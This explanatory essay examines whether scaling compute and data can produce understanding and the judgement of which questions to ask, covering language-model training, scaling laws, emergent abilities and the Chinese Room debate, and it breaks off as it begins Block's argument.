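# Whether scaling compute and data can yield understanding and judgement about what to ask

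## What is meant by scaling, understanding and knowing what to ask

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means improving a system by using more parameters, data or computation while leaving the basic method unchanged. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the system. Computation, or "compute", is the amount of calculation used to build or run it. Over the past decade, most advances in AI capabilities came from larger training runs, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts. Some researchers and company heads expect the same growth to lead eventually to superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field, whether through speed, numbers or quality of thought.

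Others doubt it. One common reason is that a larger model may answer more questions, and answer them better, without getting any better at judging which questions are worth asking. Scientists and doctors spend a good part of their working lives deciding which questions to ask. Much of the disagreement also arises because people use the same words, above all "understanding", to mean different things.

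### Training a language model

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple calculating units with a number (a "weight") on each connection between them. Most of the model's parameters are weights. The weights start out random, and training changes them a little at a time to improve the network's outputs.

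Before text reaches the network, software cuts it into tokens, which are short strings of characters, and replaces each token with a number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common program splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a long list of numbers that can represent its possible meanings, then adjusts each list based on the tokens before it. The list for "bat" may at first partly represent both the animal and the piece of sports equipment. If "baseball" came earlier in the text, the adjustments weaken the animal meaning. After its last layer, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

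In pre-training, the first stage, developers repeat this guessing over billions or trillions of examples. Suppose the model gave the true next token a probability p. Its error on that token is −ln p, so a probability of one half costs 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. The loss is the average of these errors over all N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

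For each batch of text, an algorithm works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and makes that change. This repeats for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers can use so much text because it already contains the right answer to every guess, so nobody has to label it.

The result is a "base model", which only continues text. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) compares two versions of one small model on the same prompt, in which someone says they feel overwhelmed with work and asks what to do. The base version simply continues the prompt. People who write such a sentence on the internet often go on describing their unhappiness, so a base model may well do the same and give no advice. Only the version that has gone through a further stage, post-training, treats the prompt as a request.

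Post-training uses much less data, chosen more carefully. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions and good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and a reward signal makes the better ones more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects what human raters prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is correct or a computer program passes its tests. Both kinds of reward grade answers to questions that other people supply, such as the users whose prompts the raters see or the people who compile the maths problems. A model does learn from its training text which questions people tend to ask, but a likely question may not be a worthwhile one.

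The last ingredient is extra computation at the time of use. Developers train "reasoning" models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this with a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning immediately answers "a sugar cube" and gives a strained explanation of how white sugar looks dark in coffee. A reasoning model works through the riddle line by line, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean. Its weights do not change while it does this, but it uses more computation on the question. Researchers call this test-time compute, to distinguish it from the training compute used to set the weights.

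So "more compute" can mean a bigger pre-training run, more reinforcement learning, or longer thinking per question. The distinction matters when dating a claim about scaling because, according to the same survey, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

### Three senses of understanding

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary programs that predict how far a dropped object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP is a table of past measurements, and EQUATION computes the distance from Newton's laws with the formula d = ½gt². LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of a test right and EQUATION only 76, because the formula leaves out air resistance, which affected the measurements. One imaginary scientist says LOOK-UP understands falling objects better because it scored higher.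 Her colleague chooses EQUATION, arguing that a score is only indirect evidence of understanding and that what counts is inside the program.

They use the word in two senses. On the scientist's view, understanding is the ability to get things right reliably. LOOK-UP has this ability within the range of its entries, and a finer table, with a measurement for every hundredth of a second, would make it about as reliable there as anyone could want. Most people who define understanding by ability also require success on new cases, and LOOK-UP can't give an answer for a time that is missing from its table.

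Her colleague means an internal model that explains the ability. EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance, while LOOK-UP contains only its results. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, EQUATION needs one new number, but someone would have to go there and measure every entry in LOOK-UP again. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) gives a stricter definition of this sense, under which a system understands a property of a target when it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, connects to the target in a stable way and supports reliable prediction. AI researchers often speak of a "world model", an internal structure that mirrors how some part of the world works and that the system uses to produce its answers. The definition includes use because a student whose brain somehow encodes Newton's law, but who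 misapplies it whenever it comes up, does not understand it in any useful sense.

Internal models also come in three grades, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). At the first, a model has formed a concept, which means it links the many ways one thing can appear. At the second, it has connected concepts into facts and keeps track as the facts change. At the third, it has replaced many memorised facts with one compact procedure that produces them all, as in the step from LOOK-UP to EQUATION.

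The remaining sense of understanding is conscious or meaningful grasp, and neither program looks promising here. This sense tends to involve two ideas, experience and connection. The Harvard philosopher Cheryl Chen, interviewed for the university's *Does AI understand?*, illustrates experience by pointing out that when a person says it is raining, we assume they have felt rain on their skin and perhaps regretted leaving an umbrella at home. Hilary Putnam, also a Harvard philosopher, illustrated connection by imagining an ant whose track in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. Most people would deny that the ant has drawn Churchill, since it has never had anything to do with him.

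LOOK-UP, then, has reliable ability over its range, lacks an internal model of falling, and surely has no experience of it. Its connection to the world is harder to judge. If the table contains measurements of real objects, LOOK-UP arguably has a better link to the world than a formula of unstated origin, as Chen and colleagues concede. But that link covers only certain objects on certain occasions, and few people would call it a grasp of gravity.

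In humans the three senses of "understanding" usually occur together, so one word has been enough for all of them. When a law student passes the bar exam, she has shown an ability, and examiners infer that she also has organised knowledge and knows what a contract is for. The same inference may not hold for a machine. It also helps to specify what the system is supposed to understand and how well, because it could have a good internal model of English grammar and a poor one of how stones fall.

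### Four levels of judgement about what to ask

Questions differ in how much the asker has to supply, and a physicist who studies falling bodies can illustrate the range.

Requesting a missing fact means noticing that a task already set lacks some information, and asking for it. Suppose someone is asked how long a dropped stone will take to reach the ground. She can't say, so she asks how high up it is, learns that it is twenty metres, and answers that it will take about two seconds. Even a request this simple takes some sense of what is relevant, because she has to ask for the height and not the stone's colour.

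Next she wants to know whether air resistance grows in proportion to speed or to its square. She could drop two balls of the same size and shape, one four times as heavy as the other, from high enough that both reach a constant speed. If resistance grows in proportion to speed, the heavy ball should end up falling four times as fast as the light one; if it grows with the square, only twice as fast. Dropping the same ball another fifty times would instead show how consistent her stopwatch readings are. Choosing the next experiment, in this sense, means starting with a given problem and a set of rival answers, and finding a test for which those answers predict different results.

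But she didn't have to work on air resistance. She could have spent those years studying why heavy and light bodies fall at the same rate in a vacuum. In Newton's physics, this happens because the mass that gravity pulls on equals the mass that resists being moved, but the theory doesn't explain why the two are equal. She would have had to judge whether this was a deep clue or a curiosity before she had any results. AI researchers call this kind of judgement "research taste". The term covers both choosing experiments for a given problem (experimental taste) and choosing the problem itself.

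Albert Einstein took the oddity as a clue and ended up asking how matter curves space and time. He could not have found that question by choosing carefully from a list of Newtonian ones, because Newtonian physics has no terms for it. The asker has to create the concept along with the question. Demis Hassabis, who heads the AI company Google DeepMind, made a similar distinction when he spoke to Alex Kantrowitz (2026) in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*. He argued that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving a conjecture. His example from physics was general relativity, the theory that Einstein's question led to.

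The four are not strict steps, since many scientists have been good at choosing problems but clumsy in the laboratory. But from the first to the last, less is fixed before the asker begins, and it takes longer to find out whether the result is right. The physicist can check her answer of two seconds on the spot, while her experiment with the two balls might take a week. Einstein had his first idea about falling and gravity in 1907 and finished the theory in 1915, and the eclipse observations that made it famous came in 1919. A training method that depends on quick automatic checks is obviously useful for problems like the stone, but it is not obvious how it would help produce a theory like Einstein's.

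### Three positions, and the chain of claims between them

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds that scaling is enough. He told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that clever new methods matter little and that seven ingredients matter a lot: compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, training time, an objective that developers can keep scaling, and two technical conditions that keep training numerically stable.

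Hassabis thinks scaling is necessary but not enough. He told Kantrowitz that large models will be a key component of any system with the full range of human mental abilities, but that building one will probably also take one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as memory, long-term planning and learning that continues after training.

The philosopher John Searle held that no amount of scaling can produce understanding. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, alone in a locked room, answering Chinese messages by following a book of instructions. To those outside, the person seems to understand Chinese, but Searle argued that they don't, and a longer book would not change that. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021) argues more narrowly that a machine exposed only to language cannot come to understand the world. This leaves open whether a machine that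 can also see and handle objects could.

The difference between Amodei's and Hassabis's positions is less clear than it sounds. Amodei counts reinforcement learning as a continuation of the same method, because his list requires only an objective that scales, but a stricter reader could call it a change of method. Hassabis says that scaling up itself involves innovation. How much either man is conceding depends on what counts as "the basic method".

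It is easier to see where they differ after taking the big claim apart. That scaling alone leads to superintelligence is really a chain of smaller claims:

1. More computation and data lower the loss, along fairly regular curves that researchers call scaling laws.
2. A low enough loss requires world models, because the best way to predict text is to represent what the text is about.
3. A good enough world model amounts to understanding, or brings it along.
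4. A system that understands a field can tell what bears on a problem and which questions deserve the effort, up to questions that need new concepts.
5. A system with that judgement, running fast and in many copies, outdoes the best humans in almost every field.

Someone who gives each of the five claims an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a one in three chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). This limits how much confidence the argument can support, but the overall chance of superintelligence could be higher, because it might arrive in some other way.

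Searle's objection applies to the claim that a world model amounts to understanding, and it has force if understanding means conscious or meaningful grasp. If choosing good questions takes only reliable ability, the argument for superintelligence doesn't require that kind of grasp, and a person could agree with Searle and still expect superintelligence. Amodei and Hassabis differ over a later step in the argument. Amodei told Patel that he puts about 90 per cent on a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His small remaining fundamental doubt concerns tasks that are hard to verify, such as making a scientific discovery like CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. Hassabis said in January 2026 that the systems of the day were nowhere near inventing a theory like Einstein's. Both seem to think the argument is weakest around the step from understanding a field to finding its next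 question, though Amodei is almost certain that AI will manage it.

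## What more compute and data reliably improve

Of the five claims, the claim that more compute and data lower the loss has the best evidence. In 2020 an OpenAI team led by Jared Kaplan and including Amodei showed that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as the model grows. Later work has corrected the curve's details but kept its general shape. Whether the curve has any bearing on judgement depends on what the loss measures and who chose it.

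### The formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave the best-known version. At the AI company DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, because nobody can be sure which word comes after "She opened the door and saw a". The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The exponents a and b set how fast these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

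The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times as many of both, it is 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so this step requires a hundred times as much compute. It roughly halves the loss above E. Another hundredfold increase would halve it again, bringing the total loss to about 1.75, and no amount of compute would bring the total below 1.69.

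Those constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in one of the original paper's charts, and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which matters when the formula raises a trillion to that power, and their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658.

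| Case | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times as many of both | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited parameters, still 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited parameters and tokens (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |

The correction changes E by more than the entire gain expected from the hundredfold increase under the corrected constants, so E is not a settled measure of how predictable text is. The general shape of the curve stays the same.

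Developers mainly use the formula to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data. The split is best when shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer helps, which is when a × A/N^a equals b × B/D^b. With the corrected constants, 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens give 0.028 on both sides. Since the two exponents are also nearly equal, size and data should grow at about the same rate. Kaplan's team had advised using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much data. DeepMind's Gopher, built in that period, had 280 billion parameters and saw just 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues then used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better than Gopher on nearly every test. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the formula to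 a different collection of text and found almost the same optimum for Chinchilla's compute budget, 70.0 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens.

The resulting rule of thumb, twenty tokens per parameter, only gives the lowest loss for a given training budget. Developers now often use far more tokens per parameter, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

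This reliability has limits. The formula describes the runs it was fitted to very well, but according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026), its predictions get worse the further they reach beyond those runs in compute. The curve also appears only when people train the models well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied the training settings of small models, such as how large a change each update makes to the weights. When they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 it was visible, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were less sensitive to these choices, which helps when only one attempt is possible.

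### Why a small fall in loss can matter

A small drop in loss can accompany a large gain in test scores, so the drop from 1.94 to 1.81 with a hundred times the compute may matter more than its size suggests. The corrected formula gives Gopher a loss of about 2.00 and Chinchilla about 1.97. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0 per cent and Chinchilla 67.6, where guessing would get 25. A few differences in training method may account for some of that gap, though probably not for most of it.

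One reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens reveal little about a model's skill because they are either easy for any decent model, like the end of the word "unhappiness", or impossible to predict, like the name a novelist will give to a minor character. Tokens that depend on a skill, such as the answer at the end of a calculation, are rare. If a model raises its probability for such a token from 0.01 to 0.9, the loss on that token falls by 4.5. If one token in 150 is like this, the average loss falls by only 0.03.

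Errors also compound over long tasks. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the others, and one mistake ruins the result. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show that the number of steps it can complete with a success rate of s is then

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 per cent, the task can be about 693 steps long, so improving accuracy by less than one percentage point lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same success rate.

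Sinha and colleagues tested this with a deliberately dull task. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number attached, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Larger models lasted clearly longer than smaller ones, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. Models also made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones, which violates the formula's assumption that errors are independent.

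Larger models did considerably better on a task that required no new knowledge. The task also required no planning, because the experimenters supplied the plan one word at a time. This is good evidence that scale helps models carry out a plan, but it is no evidence about whether scale helps them choose one.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In the early 2020s, some gains seemed to come all at once. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the curve for the smaller models. For example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, but scores jumped at 13 billion. The paper listed more than twenty such cases.

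In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) attributed apparent sudden jumps in ability to the scoring. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, it gets a five-digit answer entirely right with probability of about p^5. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score for complete answers goes from 3 per cent to 33 to 77. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits, performance improved smoothly with scale. More test questions showed that even the small models were above chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92 per cent of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a partly right answer.

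This explanation is convincing for arithmetic, as far as it goes. Partial credit does reveal gradual progress, but if a bill totals 8,412, an answer of 3,412 is useless even though three of its digits are right. The model's probabilities may therefore improve smoothly without a similarly smooth improvement in its usefulness.

The explanation works less well for some other tests. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same text and compared their scores with their loss. Scores on eight tests rose steadily from the start, but scores on exam questions and mathematical word problems stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The exam questions showed the same threshold when Du and colleagues used a smooth measure, the probability a model gave to the right answer.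 Another smooth measure improved earlier, though they argue that this was not real progress on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes researchers as divided over how unpredictable such jumps are. In practice, a developer who knows next year's loss can't tell from it which abilities will have become usable by then.

### Scaling reinforcement learning and thinking time

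In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers can add more problems, more attempts at each problem and more computation per attempt. Patel (2023), in *Will scaling work?*, a debate between an invented Believer and Skeptic, explains that this depends on pre-training, because a model that never solves a problem gets no reward and learns nothing. If the model succeeds once in a hundred tries, the automatic check rewards that solution and training makes it more likely. The success rate rises to ten in a hundred and then ninety, and the developers move on to harder problems.

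Patel's Skeptic answered that reinforcement learning only brings out abilities a model already has, and that nobody had shown it adding new ones. Sinha and colleagues later tested how many additions to a running total models could make in one turn. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four without writing out intermediate steps. R1, which DeepSeek made from the same base largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, managed more than 100. A version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers managed over 2,100, and the next best model of the time managed 432. Completing a hundred steps correctly when V3 failed at four is a new reliable ability by any ordinary standard, though the Skeptic could still call it latent, since V3 could surely add two numbers.

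Much of the gain came from extra thinking at test time, which also removed the tendency to make more mistakes after earlier ones. Increasing model size alone did not remove it. The form of the extra computation also mattered. Sinha and colleagues ran a smaller model several times in parallel and combined its answers, but this did not produce the improvement that a larger model did.

Real tasks show a similar trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that the best models complete half the time. Sinha and colleagues cite a doubling of this length every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Both more compute and better methods contributed to this growth, and METR's figures don't separate their effects.

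### Arguing from the trend

Most people who expect scaling to keep working are reasoning by induction. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the broadest version of the argument in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". As Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) summarise it in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, researchers have spent seventy years building human knowledge into programs for chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. This helped for a while, but general methods of search and learning then overtook it by using more compute.

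This record is strong, but people sometimes conclude too much from it. The general methods changed over time, from the search programs that won at chess to the neural networks that learned to recognise images. The record is consistent with Hassabis's expectation of one or two more breakthroughs. All four fields also had a clear way to score results, such as whether a program won the game or wrote down the right word.

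Rushing and Gomez-Lavin distinguish a weak version of the scaling hypothesis, in which a model's loss keeps falling as a power law of compute, from a strong version, in which new cognitive abilities keep appearing as the loss falls. They consider the weak version testable but dull. They find the strong version interesting but argue that no result could refute it, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

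People can turn the claim that scaling yields understanding into testable predictions about individual abilities. For example, the Word in Context test measures whether a model can tell which sense of a word a sentence uses. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it at full size, and its developers suspected that the design or the training objective was at fault. Google's PaLM, with the same basic design and about eight times the compute, then scored above chance. Anyone who had predicted this in advance would have made a risky prediction that proved correct. But few people named tests in advance, and it's easy to pick out the successes later.

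Patel's Believer argues that a trend which has lasted through eight orders of magnitude of compute will probably last through eight more. The Skeptic replies that the data will run out, guessing that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times more text than existed, and that the good text would run out in 2024. Under the formula this is a serious problem, because extra size is a poor substitute for data. The table shows that an infinitely large model trained on the original 1.4 trillion tokens would do no better than one with ten times the parameters and ten times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on 216 trillion.

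Progress did not stop in 2024. The shift towards post-training and test-time compute, which need far less new human writing, is roughly what one would expect if good text had become scarce, or if the newer methods were simply a better use of money. In either case, the shortage limits one term of one formula. It would limit AI progress as a whole only if nothing else could replace text, and in 2023 Patel put the probability of that at about 30 per cent. He gave the other 70 per cent to reaching human-level AI by 2040 through scaling combined with better algorithms and hardware, rather than scaling alone.

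The other objection, that a steady fall in loss does not imply steady improvement in any particular ability, has held up better. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tests from an earlier scaling study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse. Some of this irregularity comes from the experimental set-up, because a test that gave erratic results in one study gave a smooth curve in another. Still, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on formal logic, econometrics, college mathematics and a test of moral scenarios, despite its lower loss.

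Loss is still informative. Lourie and colleagues note in their later paper that models trained on the same text to the same loss tend to have the same abilities. Loss is therefore a good measure of a model's progress, though it poorly predicts what the model will be able to do next.

### A target that someone has chosen

These curves all measure error on a target that people chose, either a body of text or a set of problems with checkable answers. Failing to predict a pointless question adds as much to the loss as failing to predict a brilliant one, because the loss doesn't measure whether a question was worth asking.

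A system can learn things its developers don't grade. Nobody trained Chinchilla to be truthful, yet it scored 43.6 per cent on TruthfulQA, a test built around questions that tempt models into false answers, while Gopher scored 29.5. Hoffmann and colleagues took this as a sign that better text prediction alone can improve truthfulness, but Chinchilla's unprompted writing was about as toxic as Gopher's. Natural selection is a more dramatic example of a process producing abilities it didn't target, since it rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who work on number theory. The training target determines which error training reduces. It doesn't limit what else a system learns, but there is no scaling law for that additional learning.

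In principle, judgement about questions could be one of these by-products. Given the opening of an article about a question that later won its author a Nobel Prize, an ideal predictor would have to supply a question that good. But such passages are extremely rare. If one token in ten million depends on that kind of judgement, a model that went from hopeless to excellent on all those tokens would lower its loss by less than a millionth. The training signal would be tiny, and nobody could tell from a scaling curve whether the model's judgement had improved.

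## Whether any amount of computation could be understanding

Bigger models, longer training and more thinking time all add computation. Several philosophers have argued that computation alone can never amount to understanding, however much is added. If they are right, having a world model is not enough for a system to understand, at least where understanding means conscious or meaningful grasp.

### The Chinese Room

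The best known of these arguments is Searle's response to programs that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote in the 1970s to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out of the restaurant without paying. People asked whether he ate it answer no, although the story leaves this out. Schank's programs could give the same answer because they contained a "script", a general description of what happens in restaurants. *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) attacked the claim that such a program literally understands the story. Searle called this claim "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", the view that programs are useful tools for studying the mind.

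In the original version of the locked room, Searle sits inside with a batch of Chinese writing, which he can't read and might not even be able to tell from Japanese. He then receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first batch by shape alone, and a third, with rules for handing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories in English, which he understands, and he answers questions about those equally well. He still has no idea what the Chinese stories are about.

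The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces this to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

*Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (Searle, 1990) gives a more general version of the argument, based on three axioms. The first is that programs are purely formal, or "syntactic", meaning they specify operations on symbols without reference to what the symbols mean. The second is that minds have contents, or "semantics", because thoughts are about things. The third is that syntax is neither the same as semantics nor enough to produce it. Searle concludes that no program is enough to produce a mind.

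Searle concluded only that nothing could think simply because it runs the right program. People often take his conclusion to be broader than this, but he thought that brains are machines that think, and he left open whether someone might build a thinking machine out of silicon.

Searle's Chinese room argument concerns understanding as conscious or meaningful grasp, and he assumes from the start that the machine performs reliably. Suppose the people outside pass in a physicist's results in Chinese and ask what to measure next. If the room really matches a Chinese physicist, it will suggest an equally good experiment. The rule book could also contain a detailed internal model of physics. So even if the argument is sound, it doesn't limit what a program can do, and that might include judging well what to ask.

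### The whole system, and a robot

The most common reply is that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system of man, rule book, scratch paper and stored symbols does. The man only does the work of a processor. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word means hamburger.

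This answer assumes that if anything in Searle's head understood Chinese, he would know about it. Defenders of the "virtual mind" reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, reject that assumption. The philosopher David Cole imagines someone passing in questions written in Chinese, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't be Searle's, because his height and his breakfast play no part in producing them. If running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone with different memories and beliefs who shares Searle's head, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese is not evidence that this other person doesn't understand it.

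Searle found the idea of such a second understander absurd. By the same reasoning, he argued, his stomach would understand things, because digestion can also be described as information processing. A stomach can't hold a conversation, but he replied that treating conversation as proof of understanding assumes the point in dispute. Cole shows that the man's ignorance doesn't settle the matter, because a second mind might exist, but he doesn't show that one does. Searle's argument therefore depends on the axiom that syntax can't produce semantics, which the room was meant to support.

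Another reply is that a computer shut in a room can't understand, but one in a robot with a camera and arms could. The robot could see hamburgers and perhaps cook them, and so learn what the word means much as a child does. Searle pointed out that anyone who says this concedes his main point, that handling symbols isn't enough for understanding, because they add causal links with the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

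Jerry Fodor, who helped develop the theory that minds are computational, objected at the time that this example rules out at most one kind of link between symbols and things. A link that runs through a little man in the robot's head may well be the wrong kind, but other kinds could still work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that nobody knows what the right kind would be.

Searle conceded that if a robot behaved like a person over a large enough range, it would be rational and even irresistible to credit it with a mind, until one learned that a program produced the behaviour.

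### The luminous room

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to produce one token. At one operation a second, the man in Searle's Chinese room would need about 4,400 years to produce a single token by hand with Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. Searle held that speed was irrelevant, because someone who thinks slowly is still thinking.

Churchland and Churchland (1990), in *Could a Machine Think?*, printed in the same issue of Scientific American as his axioms, answered with a parody. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A sceptic of the time could have argued as follows:

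1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces are neither the same thing as luminance nor enough to produce it.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism are not enough to produce light.

To support the third step, the sceptic describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be lit, but it is pitch-black. Maxwell could only reply that the room does contain light of a kind, but that the man moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10^15, for anyone to see it. He would have been right, even though his audience would have laughed at him.

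The parody is aimed at the axiom about syntax and semantics. The Churchlands think this axiom provides 90 per cent of the support for the argument's conclusion and is almost identical to it. The Chinese Room makes the axiom tempting because no understanding seems to be going on inside the room. But people who don't know what understanding consists of can't reliably judge from appearances whether it is there.

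The Churchlands did not think the room understands Chinese. They also expected little from programs that follow written rules, because by around 1980 faster machines and larger memories were bringing smaller and smaller improvements. They had more hope for networks of simple units working in parallel, the family to which today's language models belong. Searle tried to extend his argument to these networks with a "Chinese gym", a hall full of English speakers who each do the job of one or more units. None of them understands Chinese, and the man in the room could do all their work himself, since a single processor can carry out any parallel computation one step at a time. The Churchlands answered that no single neuron understands English either. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons with more than 10^3 connections each, so simulating one in this way would take at least 10^14 people, the population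 of over 10,000 Earths. The Churchlands thought that if anyone did build such a system, the natural assumption would be that it could think.

In his rejoinder, Searle denied that light and meaning are alike in the relevant way. Electromagnetic waves have physical effects that research can discover. Symbols, considered purely as symbols, have no effect except to bring about the next step of the program, so there is nothing more to discover about them. The man in the room could decide that the Chinese characters stand for chess moves, someone looking through the window could take them for stock-market predictions, and nothing about the symbols themselves would make either reading wrong.

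He then offered the Churchlands a dilemma. If a program is an abstract pattern, it has no physical powers and the comparison with magnets fails. If they mean the physical machine that runs the program, the comparison works, but then the hardware produces the mind, which contradicts the strong AI claim that the hardware makes no difference.

A believer in scaling can accept the second half of this dilemma. They can expect a data centre to understand things without believing that a man with a rule book would, if they think the speed and physical organisation of the process are essential. Searle saw no logical reason why a computer couldn't give off consciousness as it gives off heat, although he thought the idea was scientifically out of the question. He was arguing against inferring understanding from the amount of computation.

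The luminous room doesn't support that inference either. Maxwell had independent evidence that light is electromagnetic, because the speed he calculated for his waves closely matched the measured speed of light. Nobody has a comparable measurement connecting computation with understanding. The luminous room shows that a large difference in degree can look like a difference in kind, which is a good reason to distrust the intuition about the Chinese room. But 10^15 times as much computation might equally well produce only 10^15 times as much symbol-handling.

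Searle also argued that a simulation is not the thing simulated. Nobody can run a car on a computer model of burning petrol, or digest a pizza by simulating a stomach. This argument is persuasive when the result is heat or nutrition, but less so when the result is information. A computer that adds 7 and 5 gets the same 12 as a child. If a program proposes dropping two balls of different weights to study air resistance, a physicist can run the experiment whether or not the program only simulated having the idea.

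The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further difficulty with tying understanding so closely to consciousness. If a creature could behave exactly like one that understands meaning while understanding nothing, natural selection could not have favoured one over the other, since predators and mates respond only to behaviour. Searle could answer that in animals the same brain processes produce both the behaviour and the understanding. That would explain why humans have both, but it would not rule out other machinery producing the behaviour alone.

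### A table of every conversation

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. On his view, two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible circumstance and still differ in intelligence.

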